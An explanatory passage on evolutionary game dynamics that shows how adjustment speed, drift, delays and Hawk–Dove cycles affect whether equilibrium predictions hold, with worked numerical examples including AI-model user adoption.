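An analyst can start by comparing rates of change. When ecology and strategies change at similar speeds, average ecological conditions are an unreliable basis for prediction, as *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas* (2016) notes. The equilibrium must also last long enough for the population to reach it. For example, a leading AI model typically stays on top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks. If users close 5% of the remaining gap to equilibrium each day, the gap halves in about two weeks, well within that period. At 1% a day, halving the gap takes about ten weeks, and the equilibrium will probably have moved by then.

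If the equilibrium drifts steadily, the population lags behind it by the rate of drift divided by the rate of adjustment. For example, if the equilibrium share of users moves by 0.5 percentage points a day and users close 5% of the gap each day, the actual share stays about 10 points behind.

Whether an equilibrium is locally stable depends on how fast agents update. In a system that updates in rounds, the analyst can shift the mix slightly away from equilibrium and measure what fraction of the gap the next round corrects. If the correction is less than 100%, the mix returns smoothly to equilibrium. Between 100% and 200%, it overshoots but settles, and above 200%, it swings by growing amounts. In the Hawk–Dove game, this fraction is η/2. When several variables interact, the analyst needs the Jacobian matrix at the measured speeds.

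A population that returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance may not return after a large one. In some of the games studied by Tilman and colleagues, a population returns to a mixed equilibrium after a small shift but loses one strategy after a larger one. How fast the environment changes affects how large a shift the population can recover from.

Delays need a separate test, because a system that is stable when agents respond to current payoffs can become unstable when they respond to old ones. Suppose a small deviation from equilibrium would shrink at a rate r if agents saw current payoffs, but they see payoffs from a time τ ago. The deviation still dies out if r × τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. If r is 0.2 per day, the delay must be just under eight days or shorter. With a ten-day delay, agents keep correcting a deviation that has already closed, and the swings grow.

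Finally, the analyst should ask whether the harm depends on average behaviour or on peaks. In the Hawk–Dove cycle at η = 5, the average share of hawks equals the ESS value. But two hawks meet in x² of contests, where x is the share of hawks in that round, so fights break out in 8% of contests in one round and 52% in the next. The average is 30%, compared with 25% at the ESS. If every fight does the same amount of harm, the equilibrium prediction of total harm is too low by a sixth. If a clinic can treat the injuries from fights in at most 40% of contests, it would always cope at the equilibrium, but in the cycle it is overwhelmed every other round.
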